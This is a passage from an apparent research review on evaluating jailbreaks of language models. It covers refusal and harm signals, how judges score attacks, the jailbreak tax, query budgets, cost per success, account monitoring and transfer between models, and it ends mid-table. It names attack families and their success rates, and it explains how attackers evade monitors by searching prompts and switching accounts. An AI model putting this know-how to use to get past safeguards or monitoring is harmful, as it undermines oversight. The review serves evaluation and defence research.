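These results are stronger evidence that the defence works than that the explanation is correct. The penalty raises the recognition and refusal signals separately, and the formula does not make refusal depend on recognition. So a stronger refusal signal alone might have produced much of the benefit.

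The code attack should be a good test of Chua and colleagues' account, because it leaves little harm signal for coupling to strengthen. On Llama, its score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, while the persuasion attack's score fell from 0.66 to 0.01. They see the smaller drop as support for their account. But the control model scored 0.39 on the code attack, so coupling itself lowered the score by 0.10, close to the 0.12 for each of the other two attacks. These differences are uncertain with 100 requests per attack, but they don't show that coupling fails when the harm signal is weak.

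The defence also worked on larger models, but it increased over-refusal more noticeably. Averaged over four attacks, the harm score fell from 0.62 to 0.06 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.52 to 0.15 on Qwen-2.5-72B. On CoCoNot, one of the two tests of over-refusal, refusals rose from 2.0% to 7.4% and from 2.7% to 14.8% respectively. Someone with access to the weights of the smaller Llama model could undo the protection with about 160 harmful training examples. A black-box attacker couldn't do this but could design prompts with the defence in mind, which Chua and colleagues did not test.

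### Unnoticed harm and overridden harm

A model can answer a harmful request because it fails to recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but something else overrides the refusal. The replies may look identical, but the two failures need different remedies.

The role-play experiments are the clearest evidence that a jailbreak can override a model's recognition of harm, but there is also evidence that some jailbreaks keep the model from recognising it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the request in most of the models tested. Distracting extra requests and poems tended to lower it most, so diversion may weaken recognition as well as compete with it, although these were not the most successful attacks. The paper checked its harm direction by showing that it could induce refusal. A refusal direction would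 also do this, so part of the drop may be a loss of refusal signal.

When a model recognises harm but still answers, defenders can make better use of the existing harm signal through coupling or training on mid-answer recovery. A separate detector can also use the signal to stop the reply. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard, which correctly classified 75% of persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) checks for the signal during the answer by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Harm is much easier to detect at this marker than in the words of the answer, and detection there gets easier as the answer grows longer.

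When the model doesn't recognise the harm, these methods have little to amplify. The model needs to learn from a wider range of disguised requests, or to work out a request's purpose before it answers, for instance by being trained to state the user's intent. Another option is to check the answer, which may be less disguised than the request. The answer to the question about a sequel, for example, would list the surviving characters. Checking works less well when the answer is disguised too, as it may be in the code attack.

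During a single jailbreak, a model can miss the harm at first, then recognise it and still answer. Under the rewording attack, Llama-3.1-8B showed little sign of recognising harm while reading the request, but a strong sign once it was answering. A defence that examines only the request would miss this usable signal, which appears a few words into the answer.

### How far the evidence reaches

These experiments require access to a model's weights, so they were run on open models, mostly with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. Chua and colleagues found separate harm and refusal signals during the reply in all five model families they examined, but the signals at the prompt were more entangled in Mistral and Qwen than in Llama and Gemma. Similarities between models' representations make it plausible that larger closed models have related signals, but they don't show that the same jailbreaks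 act on them in the same way.

The evidence has a bigger gap on reasoning. Most of these models answered without reasoning first, and Chowdhury and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off. Reasoning gives a model more chances to notice harm and act on it, which may be why gpt-oss-120b became safer with more of it. It helped Claude Opus 5.5 much less against implied prejudice, and the model's replies don't show whether it failed to recognise the prejudice or recognised it and answered anyway. Anthropic could look for the difference because it has the weights, but outside researchers can't.

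## How to tell whether an attack succeeded

Researchers who can't see inside a model have to judge an attack by the model's reply. Checking whether the model refused isn't enough, because it can comply with a request and still give the attacker nothing useful.

Suppose a reader asks for the ending of a detective novel, and the model replies that the ending is a triumph that ties every thread together. The model hasn't refused, but the reader has learned nothing. A second reply might describe in detail how the gardener committed the murder, although the victim's sister did it. Only a third reply, which names the sister, gives the secret away. A researcher who counts non-refusals would score all three as successes. One who requires a specific answer would count two, and one who checks the answer against the book would count one.

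An earlier study reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed part of a reply that seemed to begin dangerous instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, read the replies in full, and found that most were vague or incoherent. They got similarly empty answers from several other well-known attacks.

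### Three kinds of judge

Keyword matching is the judge that needs the least compute. A program searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and reports a success if it finds none. It always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but it counts nonsense as a success if the nonsense contains no refusal phrase. It can also miss a real success, for instance when a model apologises and then answers anyway.

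A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to output a verdict or a risk score. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, includes a classifier that takes a request and its reply and labels whether the reply is an instance of the forbidden behaviour. Classifiers can detect harm that no keyword list would catch, but they may misclassify replies unlike their training examples.

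The remaining option is to give a general-purpose language model the request, the reply and a rubric (written scoring instructions). Researchers can change the rubric without training a model. The verdicts depend on both the rubric and the model that applies it.

To compare such judges with people, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 replies and had five people rate them, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. On average, keyword matching scored the replies 0.48 higher than people did, while the HarmBench classifier and the team's own rubric judge were each within about 0.01 of the human ratings. For attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, keyword matching tended to favour those that people rated lower. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one, compared with 0.85 for the rubric judge. The negative correlation may arise because attacks that garble a request are good at preventing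 a refusal but bad at producing an answer.

### The StrongREJECT score

The rubric judge in that comparison is called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the ratings for specificity and convincingness, each from 1 to 5. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 makes the score run from 0 to 1.

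The reply that blames the gardener isn't a refusal, so $r = 0$. The judge gives it 5 for specificity because it describes the murder in detail, but only 3 for convincingness because it contradicts itself about the weapon. Its score is $(5 + 3 - 2)/8 = 0.75$. The reply that only praises the ending would get the lowest rating on both scales and score 0, the same as a refusal.

The gardener's high score also shows a limitation of the judge, which sees only the request and the reply and rates how convincing an answer is rather than whether it is true. If the false ending had been consistent, the reply could have scored 1. The instructions also tell the judge to choose the higher rating when in doubt.

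### Eight attacks under three judges

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. It scored the results with keyword matching, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of replies, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric, for which a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the average success rate over the three models.

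| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Revision guided by other models | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rephrasing | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Ending optimised using the model's weights | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search over prompts | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
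| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Low-resource languages, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, have relatively little text for a model to learn from. Translating requests into them ranked best of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but worst under the rubric judge.

The researchers reviewed the final 50 replies from Vicuna to see why. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 replies as successes, which must include at least 21 of the translations. The harmful words in the request probably triggered it.

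The classifier was not always more lenient than the rubric judge, since it found no successes for nested fiction, where the rubric judge found a 37.3% success rate. The classifier may have failed to recognise harmful content inside a story, or the rubric judge may have been too lenient. The study can't settle this because it had no independent human labels for the individual replies.

The table is also a poor guide to which attack is strongest. Some attacks got a single response per request and others up to 25. Persuasion's lead under the rubric judge may be partly due to Qwen3-30B both writing the persuasive prompts and scoring the replies. But the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% for the same attack is far too large for these problems to explain, especially given the 31 translations.

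### How well judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two existing sets of replies. One set has 400 replies from four older models, including refusals. The other has 330 from GPT-4o mini, with refusals removed, which makes the cases harder to judge. Five of the judges ran on the same language model, so differences among those five came mainly from their methods.

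A judge called JADES agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. It wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. JADES splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. For the novel, the sub-questions might be who the murderer was, how the murder happened and how the detective solved it. StrongREJECT came next, at 89.5% and 93.0%, followed by the HarmBench classifier. Judges that rely mainly on one overall verdict did worse.

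When most attacks fail, accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. People labelled only 73 of the 330 GPT-4o mini replies as successes, so a judge that rejected every reply would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another standard test set, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. Mu's figures imply that it reported 85 successes, of which 30 were false, and missed 18 real ones. The resulting success rate of 26% is close to the true 22% only because the false successes and the missed ones partly cancelled out.

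Both sets are in English. The developers of JADES built one, and the developers of another judge in the comparison built the other. This could favour those two judges, although JADES also did best on the set its developers didn't build.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), however, found that four judges did only slightly better than chance on average. It tested them on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, using 6,642 human labels. One of the judges was the HarmBench classifier, which had agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set.

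Much of the difference probably comes from which replies the researchers labelled. They included only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals that almost any judge gets right, so their result understates how accurate judges are overall. But a success rate counts only flagged replies as successes, so poor accuracy on them matters a great deal. The judges' accuracy also varied with the attack, the target model and the subject, so a good result on one set of replies is weak evidence about another.

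One remedy is to have people check a sample of the reported successes and multiply the success rate by the share that are real. If a judge reports a 60% success rate and half of the checked successes are real, the corrected rate is 30%. This corrects for false successes but not for real ones that the judge missed. False successes are more likely when an attack generates many replies per request and needs only one to pass, since the judge could mistake any of them for a success.

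Judges can also make a model look safer than it is. The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 replies from recent models and rarely counted a failed attack as a success. But they missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cyber security. A low success rate for biology may therefore be partly due to jailbreaks the judge failed to recognise.

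### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons between attacks, or between models, don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. The paper sets two conditions for a fair comparison: the two success rates must describe the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence), and each must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

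Two attack success rates aren't comparable if one method had more responses to choose from, even if every response was judged correctly. A well-known jailbreak paper reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, but its own method could choose from 392 responses per request and the rival had only one.

The choice of prompts can make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the prompts were about political activities, and they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, clearly not break it for two, and be borderline for the other seven. Models had answered 31% to 52% of the full set without any attack, which may show only that many of the prompts were harmless.

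The judge's errors can distort a comparison even when both sides use the same judge. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Suppose an attack really succeeds half the time on each of two models. On the first model's replies, the judge recognises 76% of successes and passes 16% of failures, so the reported rate is 46%. On the second model's replies, it recognises 90% and passes 30%, which gives 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the second looks much less safe.

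Real judges can also disagree about which model is more vulnerable. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave an attack a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

They recommend that researchers define success precisely, check that the requests are really harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Without that information, a difference between two papers' results is very hard to interpret. For example, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge success on AdvBench, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with rates from another paper's classifier. Comparing attacks within their study is safer, but it still assumes that GPT-4o makes similar errors when judging the replies to each attack.

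### The jailbreak tax

A judge can verify that an answer is detailed and relevant without verifying that it is correct. Correctness is hard to check for dangerous subjects because few people have the expertise and researchers usually can't see how well the same model would have answered without its safeguards.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded ordinary sums to sound sinister, which set off the model's own safety training. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

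$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

Here $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy, and $A_J$ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. If a jailbreak lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, the tax is one third.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. One attack, which has another model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other attacks reduced it by almost nothing, so teaching the model to refuse hadn't destroyed its ability to solve the problems. The loss had no clear relation to how often an attack got past the refusal. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the questions, while the attacks tested reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

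Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high for the largest Llama model, with 405 billion weights, as for the smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study by Anthropic researchers, found that the tax was clearly lower for newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with the jailbroken figures averaged over all 28 attacks.

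| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biology knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Cloning problems | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

About two thirds of Opus 4.6's total loss comes from the cloning problems. On the other four sets it lost an average of only three percentage points. Even when jailbroken, it did better on every set than Haiku 4.5 did normally.

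The two studies reached different conclusions about capability, but they tested different models and attacks. The Llama models differed mainly in size and belonged to one generation, while the Claude models spanned several generations and one could think at length before answering. Nineteen of the 28 attacks in the Anthropic study encode the text, and stronger models are better at decoding it. Decoding can't be the whole explanation, though, because jailbreaks based on role play or injected instructions also had a lower tax on stronger models, in single digits for every model above Haiku 4.5.

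Jailbreaks that added more tokens generally reduced accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.69. The relationship held for both encoded and unencoded attacks. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the graduate-level science questions, which require the most reasoning, and by 12.0% on the biology knowledge questions, which require the least. The researchers suggest, but didn't directly test, that handling a complicated prompt may compete with reasoning about the question, which is also the idea behind diversion.

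### Why a safety case can't count on the loss

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The fall from 33.1% to 7.7% is one reason for a developer not to include the jailbreak tax in a safety case. The tax offers some protection because an attacker who gets past the safeguards receives a worse answer, but that protection is weakest in the most capable models, where developers need it most.

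An average over 28 jailbreaks is also the wrong measure here, because an attacker can choose one that does little damage to the model's answers. The strongest attack in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* used an automated search to find text that misleads a guard model. Against the three models that Anthropic protected with such a guard, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful test prompts through and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The versions that evaded the guard best did no more damage to the answers than the others, so stronger safeguards don't necessarily mean worse answers for attackers who evade them.

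Jailbreaks may still substantially reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, nine jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40% on biology tasks that involved using tools and delegating work to other agents. But the researchers had adapted these jailbreaks from ones written for single questions, and jailbreaks designed for such tasks might reduce performance less.

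The study's limits affect its estimate of the tax more than its argument against relying on it. It covers one family of models, uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, and includes many jailbreaks that Anthropic's current guard models would stop. It also keeps the original question intact, in plain or encoded form. A disguise that changes what the question appears to be about could make the answer much less useful to the attacker, as in the surprise-party example. That loss depends on the request and the disguise, so a developer can't assume it in advance either. The researchers recommend that a risk assessment not lower its estimate of risk because of degraded answers unless tests of the specific model, jailbreak and task support doing so.

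## How many queries an attack really needs

Attacks that disguise their intent tend to need fewer queries than those that rely on trial and error, but they rarely need only one, and they often save queries by doing more work beforehand. Cui and colleagues reported that their single-query attack beat a rival that could use up to 20 queries. This comparison may overstate how efficient disguise is, because it counts only the queries that reach the target.

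Researchers' idea of an efficient attack has also changed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents an early iterative attack as efficient because it found jailbreaks in several dozen queries, while a search using the model's weights needed orders of magnitude more. Six months later, *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) describes black-box attacks of that kind as wasting many queries on irrelevant changes.

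### Target calls and attacker calls

He and colleagues compare attacks by ASR@B, the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within $B$ target calls:

$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1 \le b \le B} G_{i,b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, and $G_{i,b}$ is 1 if the judge counts response $b$ to request $i$ as a success and 0 if not. The attack succeeds on a request if at least one of the $B$ responses is a success. The success rate of a true single-query attack is ASR@1.

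They also report average target calls. A request that succeeds on the fourth call counts as four, and one that never succeeds counts as the whole budget. Suppose an attack with a budget of five calls per request succeeds on the first call for one request, on the fourth for another, and never for a third. Its ASR@5 is 67%, and its average is $(1 + 4 + 5)/3$, or 3.3 calls. If the budget were 100 and the third request still failed, the ASR would stay at 67% but the average would rise to 35. With a large budget, the average mostly reflects how many requests failed.

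Many attacks use a helper model to write or revise prompts, and He and colleagues call each of the helper's responses an attacker call. Attacker calls don't count toward the budget of target calls. The number of attacker calls understates the preparation behind an attack because it leaves out calls to judges and to filters that check drafts.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability $1 - p$. If attempts are independent, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

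$$P(K) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

For a weak prompt with $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. For a strong prompt with $p = 0.3$, the chance in three attempts is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. To reach 95%, the weak prompt needs 299 attempts and the strong one needs nine. A good disguise raises $p$ and so reduces the number of attempts needed, even if a single query is still unreliable.

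The formula also shows that a high success rate means little when the budget is large. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 attempts, the number allowed in the well-known paper they criticise. They also repeated plain requests to Llama 2 7B, with its word choice set to be very random. Within 50 attempts, the model gave at least one successful response to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts.

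That comparison is rough because the judges differed. The requests also came from the set that included a question about dating apps, so some of the "successes" were probably harmless. Still, anyone who claims an attack works within 50 attempts should show that it beats 50 plain repeats.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. If a model always chooses its most likely next word, repeating a prompt does not improve the chance of success. In an iterative attack, the attacker may improve the odds by using refusals to revise the prompt. The attempts end if the provider suspends the account.

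Using an average $p$ for a whole set of requests is a subtler mistake. Suppose one request succeeds on 60% of attempts and another never does. The average is 30%, so the formula gives a 66% success rate after three attempts. The actual rate is 47%, and it can't exceed 50% however many attempts are made.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat attempts as independent within a request but let $p$ vary between requests. They assume that $p$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts $N$, this gives

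$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - C N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants that depend on the attack, the model, the judge and the requests. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 40% of requests are still unbroken after 10 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, 4% are still unbroken. If all requests shared a single $p$, only about 0.01% would be left after 100.

To test the model, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using 159 requests from HarmBench. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. The simple formula, applied to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.0 points on average and never overestimated the risk. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing all 100 attempts, and the simple formula then predicts that it will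 never succeed.

The ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text started behind one that uses a specially trained prompt writer. By 15 attempts it was ahead, and at 1,000 its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other attack. Feng and colleagues report the number of attempts needed for a 95% success rate in three cases, and it ranged from 223 to 484. A test with one attempt per request would reveal very little about the risk from repeated attempts.

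### Eleven attacks with equal budgets

He et al. reran 11 published attacks, limiting each to 100 calls to the target model per request. Three of the attacks use fixed templates, one makes random changes to the request's text, and seven use a helper model. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o, with Llama Guard 4 as the judge. They turned off random word choice in the targets, so another call could help only if the prompt changed.

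On Llama-3.1-8B, an iterative attack that searches several branches of prompts had a success rate of 60.5% at five calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack that makes random changes. At 100 calls, the random attack was ahead, with 96.0% to 91.5%. Researchers could therefore make either attack look stronger by choosing the number of calls.

The table shows four of the attacks on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, averaged over the five models.

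| Target calls allowed | Rewriting before the query | Branching search | Random changes | Revision after each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

The rewriting attack, which disguises a request before sending it, had the highest success rate at every query budget. This supports the claim that disguising a request reduces the number of queries an attack must send to the target model. But the attack failed on most requests when limited to one query, and its success rate doubled when it was allowed five.

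The table also shows that assuming independence can make the formula's predictions too low or too high. Revision after each reply had a first-call success rate of 0.8%, from which the formula predicts 4% at five calls. The actual rate was 29.8%, presumably because the replies helped. For random changes, the formula predicts 94% at 30 calls, but the actual rate was 59.6%, as we would expect if some requests are much harder than others.

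Fixed templates can do well without a helper. One template that presents requests as code succeeded on 62% of HarmBench requests with a single call to Llama-3.1-8B. Methods that change the prompt randomly or revise it after each reply had still not reached 62% after ten calls. Other templates were far less dependable. A set of eight based on nested fiction succeeded on 56.5% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, 3.5% with the larger Llama model and none with gpt-oss-120b.

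Llama Guard 4 may have counted some failed attacks as successes, and each such error both raises the ASR and ends the run early. GPT-4o also judged the code templates by a stricter standard on the same JailbreakBench requests, which provides a partial check. Under that standard, the success rate of the full set of eight fell from 89% to 86% on gpt-oss-20b and from 82% to 76% on gpt-oss-120b. A lenient judge therefore explains little of that result, though it could explain more of the other results.

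Newer closed models were much harder to break with these older attacks. He and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-4o as the judge. With one target call, the average success rate was 4.7% for the rewriting attack, 3.7% for branching search and zero for random changes. With 20 calls, the first two averaged about 35% and random changes 7%. The eight code templates together succeeded on 33% of requests with GPT-5 and 11% with each of the other models. Attacks also keep improving. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 89.8% on open models within 10 target calls.

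### Work done before the query

The rewriting attack reached its high first-call rate partly by using its helper heavily. It checks drafts and may discard several before sending one. The next table shows how many calls four attacks needed to reach a given success rate on Llama-3.1-8B. Target calls are the smallest budget that reached that rate, and attacker calls are averages per request.

| Attack | Target calls for 60% | Attacker calls for 60% | Target calls for 90% | Attacker calls for 90% |
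|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting before the query | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| Branching search | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Building a varied stock of prompts | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| Revision after each reply | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | not reached |

Cutting the budget from 13 target calls to one more than doubled the number of attacker calls needed for a 60% success rate. But on Llama-3.1-70B, with a different helper and different requests, rewriting with a budget of one target call and revising after each reply with a budget of seven both needed about 3.8 attacker calls to reach 60%.

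A count of "one query" can also leave out the work of choosing a template. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran nine versions of an iterative attack on Mistral-7B, combining three sets of instructions for the helper with one, two or three rounds of revision. The best version succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, and the average across versions was 39.7%. For 88% of the requests, at least one of the nine versions succeeded.

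They summarise the gap between the best and the typical version as

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

which they call the variant sensitivity measure. It is 0 when all versions do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of many works. In this case it is $(69 - 39.7)/69$, or 0.42. For another attack, which encodes the request, they tried 36 settings on the same model. The best succeeded on 81% of requests and the average on 16%, for a measure of 0.80, while every request fell to at least one setting.

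The three one-round versions succeeded on 17%, 19% and 24% of requests when used separately. An attacker who tries all three in turn succeeds on 48%, but this takes up to three target calls per request, so it would be wrong to report 48% as a single-query result. Reporting only the 24% would be accurate, but it would leave out the two less successful versions and the requests on which only they succeeded.

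A sensible attacker would use the best version, which could be a reason to report only its result. Maple and colleagues accept that this result matters but want authors to publish the results for every version they tried. The attacker also has to find out which version is best, which took 900 runs in this experiment, one for each combination of version and request. If the attacker then uses that version on ten requests, the search adds 90 runs to each. Over 9,000 requests, it adds a tenth of a run to each, and if someone else has already published the best version, the attacker doesn't need to search at all. But developers can train against a published template, so it may not keep working with so few queries.

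An attacker can also do the trial and error on another model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that using the finished prompt on the target then takes a fraction of the resources needed to develop it there.

### Cost per success

A success rate and a query count can be combined into one figure. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a paper on a defence, divide average effort by ASR:

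$$c = \frac{\bar{b}}{\text{ASR}}$$

Here $\bar{b}$ is the average effort per request, including requests that never succeed. Over $n$ requests, the total effort is $n\bar{b}$ and the number of successes is $n \times \text{ASR}$. Dividing the first by the second gives $c = \bar{b}/\text{ASR}$, the average effort per success.

Miah and colleagues allowed an automated single-turn attack up to ten attempts per request. On the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 90.8% of requests and averaged 3.5 attempts per request, or 3.9 per success. With their defence, it succeeded on 38.3% and averaged 8.0 attempts per request, or 20.9 per success. The defence cut the success rate by a little more than half, but each success took more than five times as many attempts. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the number of attempts per success from 3.5 to 55.

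The average number of calls per success rises with the call limit, because easy requests succeed first and a persistent attacker spends the remaining calls on hard ones. In He and colleagues' JailbreakBench results, random changes needed 10.9 target calls per success when the attacker stopped after one call per request, and 59 when the attacker continued to 100. The rewriting attack's figure rose only from 2.5 to 4.5. An attacker who would accept any of a hundred forbidden answers can stop early and take the easy ones, but an attacker who needs a particular answer can't.

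How effort is measured also matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure it in arithmetic operations, so a call to a large model counts as more effort than a call to a small one. They compared three methods on nine open models with up to 8 billion weights: randomly chosen templates, revision by a helper, and a search using the model's weights. Templates reached a 50% success rate with the least computation on all nine models. Within ten attempts, though, revision by a helper ended with a higher success rate than templates on several of the models.

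He and colleagues object that a single total doesn't show which resource is scarce. An attacker who owns a computer can run a small helper model all night, but needs to keep an account to access a commercial target. Outsiders also don't know how much computation a closed model uses to produce a reply. Separate counts are more useful to a provider deciding how to limit access. Estimating whether an attack is worth the trouble means considering all the resources and effort it takes, including time spent writing templates, which neither method counts.

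### How limits and monitoring change the odds

The JailbreakBench results suggest roughly what a strict query limit would do. If attackers had five calls to the target model per request instead of 100, the average success rate would fall from 78.6% to 27.2% for random changes and from 71.6% to 36.4% for branching search. For rewriting before the query, it would fall only from 99.4% to 83.8%. Real limits are looser because they count all of an account's prompts over a period. A provider can't easily tell which differently worded prompts seek the same answer, so it can't easily limit attempts at each one, and honest users also ask more than five questions.

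Account monitoring can be more selective. Suppose a provider flags a share $f$ of an attacker's failed prompts and suspends the account at the first flag. If the attacker keeps trying until a success or a suspension, the chance of success is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If $f = 0.05$, the attacker with a 1% chance per attempt, who would eventually succeed without monitoring, succeeds only 17% of the time. The attacker with a 30% chance still succeeds 90% of the time. Even a monitor that misses 95% of failed attempts can therefore stop most attacks that need many attempts, but it does little against a prompt that usually works within a few tries.

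The calculation assumes one account and independent attempts. Attackers who can open many accounts get a new chance with each one, unless the provider links the accounts. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) found that an automated search could defeat strong deployed safeguards but set off many flags while it ran. The paper recommends monitoring interactions in batches as well as one at a time. The best time to catch such an attacker is during the search, because if it yields a prompt that works for many requests, the attacker can use that prompt from a new account and set off few flags.

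## Whether an attack on one model works on another

An attacker can prepare a prompt on a private copy of an open model, but this helps only if the prompt also works on the intended target. Jailbreaks that work on one open model often work on others, especially if they work well on the first. They seem to work much less often on the leading commercial systems.

### The same prompt or the same method

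A claim that an attack "works on other models" can mean two things. The first is transfer, where a prompt made for one model, the source, also succeeds on another without changes. The second is that the attacker can run the same method again on the other model and get new prompts that work there.

Suppose a reader spends an evening finding a question that gets one chatbot to reveal the ending of the detective novel. If the same question works on a rival chatbot, the prompt has transferred. If the reader needs another evening to find a different question, only the method has transferred, and the rival's provider has the failed attempts in its log.

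Transfer is also different from universality, because an attack can be universal on one model and fail on all others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes a universal attack as one that works on any input, such as a single piece of text that gets a model to comply with many different requests.

"Transfer rate" is ambiguous. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts succeed on the source model. On the target model, 20 of those 40 succeed, along with 5 that failed on the source. The transfer rate could be 20% (prompts that succeed on both models), 25% (all prompts that succeed on the target) or 50% (prompts that succeeded on the source and also succeed on the target, as a share of the source's successes).

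*SoK* measured how well both attack methods and individual prompts carry over between models. It ran 13 attacks on ten models, then took prompts made on four source models and sent them unchanged to three others. The table gives average success rates for six of the attacks.

| Attack | Run on each of ten models | Prompts reused on three other models |
|---|---|---|
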